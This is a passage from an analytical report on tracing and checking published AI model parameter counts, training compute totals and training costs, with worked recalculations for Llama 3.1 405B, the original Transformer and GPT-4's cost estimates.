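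Tracing the sizes further back takes longer, because a footnote gives five web addresses for all of them without matching any number to an address. One address leads to Thompson's page about o1, which puts o1 at 200 billion parameters, so the paper's 300 billion for o1-preview came from somewhere else or from an earlier version of the page. An archived copy would help here, as Thompson has kept updating the page. He assumes that GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters and that o1 is the same size but uses more computation on each answer. He supports the second assumption with prices, since OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of output for o1-preview and $15 for GPT-4o. He doesn't support the first, and says that he has "no inside information" and that any estimate remains speculative. A checker who follows this link to find the origin of "GPT-4o, about 200 billion" therefore finds only an assumption.

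The figure of 8 billion for GPT-4o mini has a similar history. *How many parameters does GPT-5 have?* (2025) describes asking an AI research tool for the sizes of OpenAI's models. The only mention the tool found in the literature was a medical preprint that put GPT-4o mini on the same order as a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The tool reported this with complete confidence, but the preprint was loosely citing an off-hand comment in an email. "On the same order as 8 billion" could mean 5 billion or 15 billion, and a table entry of "8B" doesn't show that range.

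Some authors do pass such numbers on properly. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) takes its GPT-4o sizes from Ben Abacha and colleagues, calls them third-party estimates and adds that the people who tabulated them did not present them as vendor figures. The researchers knew of no estimate worth citing for three other closed models, so the paper reports those sizes as undisclosed "rather than guess." But the citation leads only to people who collected the numbers, so a checker who needs the size for a calculation would still have to go through the five addresses.

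A number deserves less trust when the source mentions it only in passing, even if the source is good on its main subject. The CodeFusion and MEDEC papers both gave model sizes as background. CodeFusion's main result compares it with systems of up to 175 billion parameters and would stand if ChatGPT's row were deleted, and MEDEC's medical findings don't depend on how big GPT-4o is. Authors and reviewers have little reason to check such details. The MEDEC paper also gives GPT-4o mini a version name from May 2024, two months before OpenAI announced that model.

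### Kimi K2 Thinking: a cost the company would not endorse

In November 2025 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model. Reports soon followed that it had cost $4.6 million to train. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* gives that cost "according to CNBC" and notes that it is $1 million less than DeepSeek's reported cost for V3. A United Nations University page uses the number in a heading about a "$4.6 Million Disruption" and argues that the advantage of having more compute is disappearing.

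Both lead back to the US broadcaster CNBC, whose report cited "a source familiar with the matter", according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. The United Nations University page keeps that attribution, but the comparison with DeepSeek omits it and so places an anonymous claim beside a cost that a company had published about its own model. The Decoder also applies the $4.6 million to "Kimi K2", the model that Moonshot had released in July and then trained further to make K2 Thinking. If that is right, the number leaves out the extra training. If the source meant K2 Thinking, the number might cover both stages or only the second. Nobody can tell which is correct without knowing what the source said.

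It is also hard to tell how the source would know the figure. A "source familiar with the matter" might be an engineer who saw the accounts, or an investor who heard a number in a presentation. The motive is easier to guess, because a low cost is good publicity for a start-up competing with much richer American companies.

Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, responded on November 11 in a Reddit question-and-answer session. Lv (2025) reports in *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2 'Isn't Official'* that he said the figure "is not an official number" and that the cost is hard to quantify because research and experiments make up a major part of it. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the Chinese technology site TMTPost, quotes him as saying "That number isn't official" and mentioning "exploration, failed experiments, and endless iteration." Both versions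 are in quotation marks, so at least one is not his exact wording. Anyone quoting him should check the Reddit thread.

Yang called the $4.6 million figure "not official", which is weaker than calling it false. He did not say whether the real cost was higher or lower, and he gave no other number. His answer leaves no reason to think that Moonshot stands behind the figure, and some reason to think that the company's total spending on the model was higher. He had little to gain by distancing himself from a flattering number, which makes the remark somewhat more believable. South China Morning Post's *China's Moonshot claims to build models with fewer high-end AI chips* (2025) reports that a Moonshot executive said in the same session that the company had trained K2 Thinking on Nvidia's H800 chips. Knowing the chip type would help with an independent estimate, but only alongside a number of chips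 or GPU-hours.

### The Admiralty code

Once the checker knows who made a claim, it helps to record how much trust it deserves in a form that others can compare. Intelligence services have long done this with the Admiralty code, which takes its name from the former headquarters of the British navy and which NATO also uses. It gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information:

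| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends on the source's record and access to the facts. The number depends on how well the claim fits with everything else the checker knows. Because the two are separate, the checker can record that a reliable source has passed on something improbable (B5), or that other people have confirmed a habitual liar's story (E1). F and 6 mean that the checker has no basis for a judgment, not that the checker has reason for distrust.

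Reasonable grades for the kinds of source that come up most often in compute and cost estimates would be:

| Kind of source | Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company paper, on its own model | CodeFusion has 75 million parameters | B2 | The authors built it, but nobody else has confirmed the count |
| Company paper, on another company's model | ChatGPT has 20 billion parameters | F6 | The authors had no direct knowledge |
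| Executive's remark | Research and experiments are a major part of Moonshot's training costs | B2 | Yang can see the accounts, but has published none of them |
| Anonymous leak | Kimi K2 cost $4.6 million to train | F3 | Readers can't identify the source; the amount is plausible next to DeepSeek's |
| Third-party estimate | Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train | B3 | Epoch AI names its method, but the method is imprecise |

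The two rows for company papers come from the same authors and the same table. The grade for a fact in a company paper should depend on whether the authors were in a position to know that fact, but people tend to give the whole paper a high grade.

CNBC's reputation supports a B for the outlet and is a good reason to believe that somebody gave its reporter the leaked figure of $4.6 million. It doesn't show whether that person was right, which the reporter is in a much better position to judge than the reader. If the claim table has room, it can record both grades, B for the outlet and F for its source.

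The code was designed for reports of things people had seen or heard, so it fits third-party estimates badly. An estimate is a calculation, so the grades of its inputs matter most. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* supplements the benchmark method with a remark that Claude 3 Opus is "known to be similar in training compute to GPT-4", without saying who knows this. That remark is a separate claim and needs its own row and its own search for an origin.

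A grade also doesn't measure how far off a number might be. A B3 claim could be wrong by 10 percent or by a factor of 10, so the uncertainty column is still necessary.

### How consistently people use the code

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968), psychologists working for the US Army, studied how reports had been rated under the code in field exercises. About 87 percent of the ratings were matching pairs, such as A with 1 or B with 2. Many more should have been mixed if people had judged the source and the information separately, so they seem to have usually made a single judgment and used it for both.

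Samet (1975) asked Army officers how likely reports with various ratings, such as "B2", were to be true. The officers gave quite different probabilities for the same rating, and the number influenced them more than the letter did. Two people who both rate a report "B2" may therefore disagree about how likely it is to be true.

These studies are old, and military field reports are very different from parameter counts, but the same problems could easily arise in a claim table. To reduce them, the checker can choose the letter before considering whether the claim is plausible, and write a short reason next to each grade, as in the table above. When two checkers disagree, their reasons will show whether they have different information or just use the scale differently.

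### Why five citations can be one piece of evidence

Grade 1 requires confirmation by other sources, and it is easy to award by mistake. Many web pages give $4.6 million as the cost of Kimi K2 Thinking, but if they all depend on CNBC's anonymous source, they count as one piece of evidence.

Probability theory shows how much this matters. A report changes the odds that a claim is true as follows:

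odds after the report = odds before × P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if it is false)

Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a report of it is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 percent. Five independent reports of the same quality would raise them to 3⁵ = 243 to 1, or over 99 percent. But if four of the five were copied from the first, they would have appeared after it whether or not the claim was true, so the probability stays at 75 percent.

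An outlet that calls its own contacts before repeating a story adds some evidence, because it might have found that the story was wrong. The two accounts of Yang's answer on Reddit also support each other to a degree, since two writers reported the same event. They make it very likely that he said the number wasn't official, but they are still a single source on how much Moonshot spent.

A checker can trace each page's citations back to their origins and count how many separate origins there are. Many of the pages with details of GPT-4's training, for example, depend on the one leak. Where pages don't cite anything, the checker can look for other signs of copying, such as the same odd rounding, a shared mistake or nearly identical wording. The table in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* gives GPT-4o about 200 billion parameters and GPT-4o mini about 8 billion. The MEDEC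 paper gives the same two numbers, which suggests they have a common origin. But the whole table can't have come from the MEDEC paper, because that paper gives ChatGPT 175 billion parameters and the table gives gpt-3.5-turbo 20 billion.

Agreement on a round number can be misleading even when the sources are good. Erdil's Epoch AI article, *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, also puts GPT-4o at around 200 billion parameters. It would be a mistake to count Erdil, Thompson and the MEDEC paper as three independent estimates, because Thompson only supposes the number and the MEDEC paper's figure comes from the web. Erdil's figure may be the only one of the three that was derived.

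An estimate that uses a different method is a better test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) infers the size of closed models from how many facts they can reproduce. According to the critical review *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, this method gave 720 billion parameters for GPT-4o, 3.6 times the usual figure, and 3.5 trillion for o1, more than 17 times Thompson's number. Part of the gap could come from one estimate counting total parameters and the other only active ones. The new method may also be inaccurate. Either way, the disagreement shows that the apparent consensus on 200 billion was much weaker than the number of citations suggested.

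### Measuring how concentrated the evidence is

Costa measured this problem across a collection of evidence about AI progress. His audit covers public information up to August 12, 2026, and includes 71 quantitative events, mostly benchmark results. Of these, 52 came from a single programme at METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

To summarize the concentration, he used the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of each source's share. If one source supplied everything, the index would be 1, and if 16 sources contributed equally, it would be 1/16, or about 0.06. In Costa's record, 16 sources appear at least once, and METR's share dominates the sum:

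(52/71)² + the other 15 sources ≈ 0.536 + 0.006 = 0.542

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally weighted sources that would be just as concentrated:

1 / 0.542 ≈ 1.85

One source supplied 52 of the 71 events, and the other 15 sources supplied the remaining 19. The concentration index is 0.542, which means the events are about as concentrated as if they had come from fewer than two sources. These figures are consistent with each other only if none of the 15 smaller sources supplied more than three events.

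The index counts source names rather than origins, so two sources that rely on the same data count as two. The real concentration can therefore be higher than the index, but it can be lower only if one name covers several teams that worked separately. Costa doesn't blame METR for the result, and praises it for documenting its limitations. He argues that 52 measurements from one set of tasks may share the same errors, and that there are too few similar programmes to reveal them.

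The 52 events are measurements of capability, so the index of 0.542 doesn't describe compute estimates. The audit found that all 35 open-weight systems in the record (models whose parameters anyone can download) had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed systems had none. Outside estimates are therefore missing mostly for systems whose developers publish the least about them.

Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and he chose the 62 systems for an analysis he had planned rather than as a representative sample. He lists four systems he knows are missing. The proportions could be quite different in another selection, although closed models are unlikely to be better documented than open ones.

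The compute values that the record does contain also come from fewer independent sources than are named. Costa took them mainly from Epoch AI and Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on long-term trends, and added developers' own reports where appropriate. But the Our World in Data series is processed Epoch AI data, so a checker who marked an estimate as confirmed because it appeared in both places would be counting Epoch AI twice.

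## Recalculating a compute figure

Once the checker knows where the inputs came from, the next step is to test whether they produce the published total. The best order is to check units and powers of ten, then definitions, then inputs, then arithmetic, and finally to calculate the same quantity a second way. The first checks take minutes and catch the largest errors, and repeating a multiplication is pointless if one of the numbers is in the wrong unit.

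### From units to arithmetic

A reader can check the units by writing one next to every number and cancelling them. Chips × seconds × FLOP/s per chip leaves FLOP. Someone who enters days where the formula needs seconds gets a total 86,400 times too small. Converting "billion" and "trillion" to 10⁹ and 10¹² before multiplying also helps, since confusing the two changes the result by a factor of 1,000.

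Even careful papers contain unit errors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on Llama 3.1 405B and smaller models, describes "a batch size of 8M sequences of 8,192 tokens" early in training. (A batch is the text a model processes between two adjustments of its parameters.) Taken literally, that is 66 billion tokens per batch, so training on 15.6 trillion tokens would have taken fewer than 240 batches. The paper's training schedule has 1.2 million. Meta must have meant 8 million tokens per batch, because earlier batches held 4 million tokens and later ones held 16 million. With those sizes, the run would have taken about 1.15 million batches, which fits the schedule.

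A wrong unit is harder to notice when the arithmetic around it is correct. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, a kind of model in which simple additions replace most multiplications. By their figures, a multiplication and an addition in 16-bit format together use 7.66 picojoules, compared with 0.20 for BitNet. They divide the 6 in the usual formula by the ratio of these figures, 38.3, and suggest a coefficient of 0.16. But the ratio compares energy, and an operation that uses less energy is still one operation. Even if BitNet removed every multiplication, the additions would remain, and the coefficient would fall only to about 3. A regulator who used 0.16 would understate the compute by a factor of at least 18.

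Next come the definitions. Erben and colleagues show how much they can change a total. When a developer merges several specialized versions of one model, they count the shared base model once and add the specialized training of each version. They treat a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models differently. If a developer combined ten models that had each taken 10²⁵ FLOP, they would by default count only the largest, which gives 10²⁵ rather than 10²⁶. (Erben and colleagues concede that their rule could let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.)

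The third check is whether each input matches its original source, both in value and in what it describes. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that Meta used 39.3 million GPU-hours and 16.55 trillion tokens to train Llama 3.1 405B. Both numbers come from Meta, but the 39.3 million GPU-hours are the total for three models. The 405B model took 30.84 million, according to Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalog page that reproduces Meta's own description of the models. The 16.55 trillion tokens are the recommended amount of data that Meta calculated from a scaling law, a rule fitted to small training runs and used to predict larger ones. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens. These errors of 27 and 6 percent are too small to make an estimate look implausible, so the only way to find them is to open the source.

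The checker can then redo the arithmetic. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, estimates the compute of a list of open models with the standard operation-count formula, and most of the rows are easy to reproduce. For Tri-7B, however, 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens give 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, while the table lists 9.3 × 10²². That total would be right for 7.75 billion parameters, so the authors may have rounded the model's size in the table but not in the calculation. An 11 percent gap hardly matters here, but it is a reason to recalculate from unrounded inputs where they are available.

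Columns of percentages are quick to test because they should add up to 100. The Llama paper lists the causes of 419 unexpected interruptions to training, and its percentages add up to only 94.9. The error is in the first row, which gives 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1 percent, when 148 out of 419 is 35.3 percent. The paper also says that GPU problems caused 58.7 percent of the interruptions. That figure is the sum of the printed percentages, so it contains the same error, and the counts give 64 percent. Notebookcheck repeated the 30.1 percent figure.

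Formulas with exponents need extra care, because a small rounding error in the exponent can change the result a lot. Meta's scaling law, as printed, recommends this amount of data for a given compute budget:

recommended tokens = 0.29 × (training compute)^0.53

For 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the law with its published, rounded constants gives 10.5 trillion tokens rather than the 16.55 trillion in the paper. At this scale, raising the exponent by 0.005 raises the result by about a third, so rounding can explain much of the gap, but not all of it. Even the largest constants that round to the published values give only 14.3 trillion. Anyone who wants to reuse the law should get the original constants from Meta or fit the curve again.

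### Common errors and their size

Most errors in compute estimates change the total by a predictable factor:

| Error | Effect on the total |
|---|---|
| Counting a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation | Half the correct value |
| Using the peak speed with sparsity for ordinary training | 2 times too high |
| Using total instead of active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model | Too high by total ÷ active parameters |
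| Using the peak speed of the wrong number format | 2 times too high or too low for 8-bit and 16-bit formats |
| Leaving out post-training | Negligible for Tülu 405B; half the correct value if post-training took as much compute as pre-training |
| Counting the base model twice | Up to 2 times too high |

The second row comes from how chip makers advertise speed. Nvidia's recent chips can skip half the multiplications if the developer sets half the parameters to zero in a regular pattern, which is called sparsity. The data sheet lists a peak with sparsity that is twice the "dense" peak, which applies to ordinary training. Nvidia gives the H100 a dense peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 16-bit format and 1,979 × 10¹² in 8-bit format. The 16-bit peak with sparsity is also 1,979 × 10¹², so an analyst who enters that figure for a 16-bit training run may have mistakenly used either the peak with sparsity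 or the 8-bit peak.

For mixture-of-experts models, the error can be much larger than a factor of 2. It would be almost a factor of 8 for the 2026 model whose size Vladimir Nesov estimated.

Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in the training compute of a model built on it. Adding up database entries therefore usually counts the base model twice, once in its own entry and once in the later model's.

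The table can also help explain a discrepancy. If two estimates of the same training run differ by a factor of almost exactly 2, the checker should look for one of the errors with that factor before questioning the chip count. Errors can also cancel. If an analyst uses the H100's sparse peak and measures utilization against it, the peak is twice as high and the utilization half as high, perhaps 20 percent instead of 40, so the product is correct. Correcting only the peak would introduce an error, so peak speed and utilization should be checked together to make sure they follow the same convention.

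### Llama 3.1 405B: a total that passes

Llama 3.1 405B is one of the few very large models for which a checker can go through all five steps using the developer's own numbers. The definitions are clear: Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is for pre-training, and the model has no inactive parameters. The operation count already used to test the formula gives

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

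The result matches Meta's figure to two digits. Meta probably used the same formula, since the more detailed count comes out higher. If so, the match confirms the multiplication but provides no new evidence about the inputs.

The hardware figures can be used to check the reported total. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that each chip achieved 380 to 430 × 10¹² FLOP/s, at a utilization of 38 to 43 percent. Dividing the speeds by the utilizations gives a peak of about 1,000 × 10¹² FLOP/s, close to the H100's dense 16-bit peak of 989 × 10¹². This rules out the sparsity error and the number-format error. Multiplying the 30.84 million GPU-hours by 3,600 seconds per hour and by the middle speed of 400 × 10¹² FLOP/s gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But chips only reach that speed while training is running, and Meta says that useful training took up just over 90 percent of the elapsed time. Multiplying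 by 0.9 gives 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 5 percent above the reported total.

An analyst can also use the GPU-hours to estimate how long training took. On 16,384 chips, 30.84 million GPU-hours would take 78 days. The paper's interruption table covers 54 days, which Meta calls a "snapshot". An analyst who mistook those 54 days for the whole run would get about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which looks plausible but is more than a quarter too low.

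The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the reported speed already contains an operation count. Developers usually get this speed by multiplying the number of tokens the chips process per second by a calculated number of FLOP per token. If the parameter count were wrong, the speed would be wrong by the same factor and both methods would still agree. The check therefore tests the number of tokens. At 400 × 10¹² FLOP/s, the GPU-hours are enough for 15.1 to 16.4 trillion tokens, depending on how Meta counted the FLOP per token, and Meta reports 15.6 trillion.

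A cruder check avoids this problem. At peak speed, the chips could have done 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30.84 million hours. The reported total is 35 percent of that, well within the normal range for utilization. This check wouldn't reveal an error of 20 percent, but a total that was wrong by a factor of 4 would imply a utilization of either 9 percent or an impossible 138 percent.

Readers can check the figure in two more ways. Nvidia calculates that training the model on one sequence of 8,192 tokens takes 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which comes to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 15.6 trillion tokens. To test a method of estimating compute from benchmark scores, Epoch AI applied it to this model. It got 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when it withheld only this model's true compute, and 4.6 × 10²⁵ when it withheld the true compute of the whole Llama 3 family.

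| Route | Result (FLOP) | Inputs shared with Meta's total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens |
| Nvidia's count per sequence | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | Model design and tokens |
| GPU-hours × reported speed × 0.9 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | Parameters, through the speed |
| GPU-hours × peak speed × 30 to 50 percent | 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ | None |
| Benchmark scores | 2.6 or 4.6 × 10²⁵ | None directly |

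The methods that share the most inputs with Meta's total give the closest results to it, as expected. The last two methods are less precise but provide better evidence that the total is roughly right. Together, the checks make it very likely that pre-training took between 3.5 and 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, provided that Meta reported its inputs honestly.

### The original Transformer: a matching total that hides two errors

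*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Epoch AI's guide to estimating compute uses the larger of the paper's two translation models as a worked example. Epoch AI calculates 2.1 × 10⁸ parameters, "matching the reported 213 million parameters in the paper," and 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of training compute. The arithmetic is correct, but two of the inputs are wrong, and their effects on the parameter count almost cancel. The corrections below are this report's own, recalculated from the two documents with the steps shown so that readers can repeat them.

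The model has 18 attention sublayers, which let each token draw on information from other tokens, and 12 fully connected sublayers, which process each token separately. Inside the model, each token is a list of 1,024 numbers. An attention sublayer has 16 "heads", each of which converts the full list into three shorter lists of 64 numbers. The paper gives the dimensions of these conversion matrices explicitly, and for this model they are 1,024 by 64. Epoch AI's general formula for attention is fine, but the example enters 64 as the input width instead of 1,024:

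- Epoch AI's example: 16 × (64 × 192 + 64 × 1,024) = 1.2 million parameters per sublayer
- With the paper's input width: 16 × (1,024 × 192 + 64 × 1,024) = 4.2 million parameters per sublayer

The 192 is three lists of 64 numbers, and the last term in each line is for combining the heads' results. Over 18 sublayers, the example loses 53 million parameters.

The other error is in the embeddings, the matrices that turn tokens into lists of numbers. The model uses a matrix of the same size for the input language, for the output language, and at the end to turn its results back into tokens. Epoch AI counts three separate matrices, each for a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, or 92 million parameters in total. But Vaswani and colleagues used one matrix for all three, and their English-German vocabulary had about 37,000 tokens. One matrix of that size has 38 million parameters, so the example overcounts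 by 54 million.

| | Epoch AI's example | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Attention parameters | 22 million | 75 million |
| Fully connected parameters | 101 million | 101 million |
| Embedding parameters | 92 million | 38 million |
| Total parameters | 215 million | 214 million |
| FLOP per token, forward pass | 3.1 × 10⁸ | 4.2 to 4.3 × 10⁸ |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 7.0 × 10¹⁸ | 9.3 to 9.7 × 10¹⁸ |

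Both parameter totals are within about 1 percent of the paper's 213 million, so comparing totals can't distinguish the wrong calculation from the right one. The errors don't cancel in the compute estimate, because looking up a token's embedding takes almost no arithmetic, and Epoch AI's guide correctly assigns it 0 FLOP. Multiplying by the final matrix takes the same compute whether or not the model also uses that matrix elsewhere. The extra embedding parameters therefore add no compute, but each missing attention parameter would have added some for every token.

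In the forward pass, with the correct input width, an attention sublayer takes 8.5 × 10⁶ FLOP per token and a fully connected one takes 1.7 × 10⁷. All 30 sublayers together take 3.5 × 10⁸. The final matrix adds 6.1 × 10⁷ with a vocabulary of 30,000 or 7.6 × 10⁷ with 37,000, which produces the range in the table. Multiplying the total by 3 to include the backward pass, by 25,000 tokens per batch and by 300,000 batches gives 9.3 to 9.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure is too low by a factor of about 1.4.

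Each batch held about 25,000 tokens in the source language and 25,000 in the target language. Epoch AI correctly used 25,000 as the batch size, rather than the total of 50,000. Source tokens go through only the first half of the model and target tokens only the second, so one token of each kind adds up to one pass through the whole model.

The short formula would have exposed the problem in seconds:

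6 × 213 × 10⁶ × 25,000 × 300,000 = 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The two calculations should agree to within a few percent, because both count the operations of the same model on the same data, and the sentences in that data are too short for their length to matter. A gap of a factor of 1.4 is therefore a warning sign, though it would be unremarkable between an operation count and a hardware estimate.

The hardware method would not have exposed the error. Vaswani and colleagues report 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, calculated as 3.5 days × 8 Nvidia P100 chips × 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip. They describe that speed as an estimate of what the chip could sustain, but it is close to the peak on Nvidia's data sheets (9.3 or 10.6 × 10¹², depending on the version). Their total is therefore roughly what the chips could have done at full speed. Against that total, Epoch AI's figure implies a utilization of 30 percent and the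 corrected figure about 41 percent, and both look normal. The paper's smaller model doesn't show which is right either. The short formula gives it 9.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP against a hardware figure of 3.3 × 10¹⁸, or 30 percent, but a larger model can easily use the same chips more efficiently.

For a model from 2017, none of this changes any conclusion, and an error of a factor of 1.4 is well within the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for its most reliable estimates. The mistakes matter more if people use the example as a template, because anyone who copies the method with 64 as the input width will undercount attention in their own model. Checking the parts as well as the total can catch errors that cancel. Here, comparing the attention and embedding rows with the paper would have revealed both mistakes.

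### When agreement between two routes means little

When two calculations of a compute figure agree, the agreement is evidence only about the inputs they don't share. A shared input could be wrong by any amount and the results would still agree. Before counting the second calculation as confirmation, the checker should list the inputs to both and cross out the shared ones, including any that one calculation uses indirectly, such as the parameter count used to work out Meta's reported speed.

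Sometimes a recalculation provides no independent evidence. Epoch AI lists Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Meta, but calculated its figure from the parameter count and dataset size that Meta published. The utilization leaked for GPT-4 probably has the same problem, if someone calculated it from the leaked total.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could compare a company's compute figures with an estimate based on the energy used in training. That would work if the energy was metered, but published emissions figures may be calculated from the GPU-hours themselves. Microsoft's catalog page gives greenhouse gas emissions of 420, 2,040 and 8,930 tons for Meta's three models. Dividing each by the model's GPU-hours gives 0.29 kilograms per GPU-hour every time. Meta evidently multiplied the GPU-hours by a constant, so working backward from the emissions would only give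 the same GPU-hours.

Agreement between the two routes also doesn't rule out small errors. Hardware and operation counts typically differ by a factor of 1.4 and, according to Erben and colleagues, by up to 2, so smaller errors can go unnoticed, as the one in the Transformer example would have. Erben and colleagues propose that if a company's two figures differ by a factor of more than 10, a regulator should treat this as evidence that the company broke the reporting rules. That threshold is sensible for accusing a company but much too loose for checking an estimate, where a factor of 3 already calls for an explanation.

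When the routes disagree, averaging them is usually a mistake, because if one input is wrong, the average is wrong too and the error is harder to find. It is better to compare the ratio of the results with the table of common errors, then work out what value each doubtful input would need for the routes to agree. If that value is impossible, such as a utilization above 100 percent, the checker can look elsewhere for the cause. If the checker can't find the cause, the estimate should show both results.

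None of these checks can expose a company that invents a consistent set of numbers. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has this weakness because the company supplies the inputs to both routes. They suggest that regulators also get usage records from the cloud providers that rent out the chips, which would set an upper limit on the size of a training run. These records are less useful when the developer owns the data center. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on its own clusters, so the usage records would also come from Meta.

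## Establishing what a cost figure includes

A cost in dollars can cover almost anything a company spends, whereas a compute total counts only operations. Published costs for GPT-4 range from $40 million to $800 million, and most of that range would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts of the training run. Before recalculating a cost, a checker should write what it covers alongside the other definitions above the claim table.

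### The choices behind a cost

The method of pricing the hardware usually affects a cost figure more than any other choice. An analyst can count the full purchase price of the chips, servers and networking, or amortize it, counting only the value that the hardware lost during the training run. The simplest method is to multiply the run's GPU-hours by a cloud provider's rental price, whether or not the developer rented the hardware.

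The analyst also has to decide whether to count only the final training run or the whole development of the model, including experiments and failed runs, and whether to add staff, energy and data. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated how much several of these choices matter. Their study, by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford University, is the source for all but the last row of this table:

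| Choice | Options | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price of hardware | Amortized, rental or purchase | Rental is about 2 times the amortized cost, purchase 10 to 100 times |
| Scope | Final run or whole development | Development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run |
| Staff | In or out | 29 to 49 percent of development cost, including company shares |
| Energy | In or out | 2 to 6 percent of development cost |
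| Data and buildings | Usually out | Not estimated |
| Year of the dollars | Year of spending or a fixed year | About 18 percent between 2020 and 2023 |

According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, cloud prices already include electricity and networking. Adding an electricity bill to a cloud rental cost therefore counts the power twice.

The last row is US consumer price inflation. It matters little for a single estimate, but a comparison of GPT-3 (2020) with GPT-4 (2023) should use dollars of the same year. The hourly chip price should still date from the time of the training run, since the rent for a given chip usually falls as newer chips come out.

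### Converting FLOP to dollars

When a developer has published neither a cost nor GPU-hours, an analyst can convert training compute into a rental cost in two steps:

GPU-hours = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s at 40 percent utilization and $2 an hour, the steps give

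10²⁵ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 7.0 million GPU-hours

7.0 million × $2 ≈ $14 million

This is the rental cost of one successful run. It includes no staff and no experiments.

In the Epoch AI article *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use the same conversion for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. They assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and a pre-training utilization of 15 to 35 percent. They use that utilization range because the companies' H800 chips match the H100's peak speed but have slower memory and connections. With these assumptions, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost between $12 million and $56 million. The $14 million estimate above is near the bottom of that range because it assumes utilization above 35 percent.

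Denain and Wu give two different ranges of utilization for reinforcement learning. The main text says 5 to 20 percent, but the appendix, which describes the simulation, says 1 to 10 percent. The second range's geometric midpoint is about a third of the first's, so the same number of FLOP would cost about three times as much at the lower one. A checker would have to read their code to see which range produced the published results.

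Compute figures can themselves be derived from costs, which can make a cost estimate based on them circular. Epoch AI's compute figure for Mistral Large, for instance, comes from the reported training cost and a cloud price. Converting that figure back into dollars just gives the reported cost again, perhaps slightly changed if the conversion uses a different price.

### GPT-4, from $40 million to $800 million

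Cottier and colleagues calculate that amortized hardware and energy for GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, the lowest of the well-known figures for the model. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, which Epoch AI helped prepare, gives $78 million at cloud prices. SemiAnalysis also used a rental price and got $63 million.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a lower limit. According to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he was asked at an MIT event whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, and he answered that it had cost more. He did not elaborate, and Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, notes how vague this was. At the high end, an independent analyst estimated in 2023 that creating GPT-4 had cost about $500 million, and Cottier and colleagues put the purchase price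 of the hardware at $800 million.

| Cost | Given by | What it covers | Price of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Cottier and colleagues | Final run, with energy | Amortized |
| $63 million | SemiAnalysis | Final run | Rental |
| $78 million | Stanford HAI | Final run | Rental |
| $90 million | Cottier and colleagues | Hardware for the whole development | Amortized |
| More than $100 million | Sam Altman | Not stated | Not stated |
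| About $500 million | Independent analyst | Creating the model, including operating costs | Purchase |
| $800 million | Cottier and colleagues | Hardware used in the final run | Purchase |

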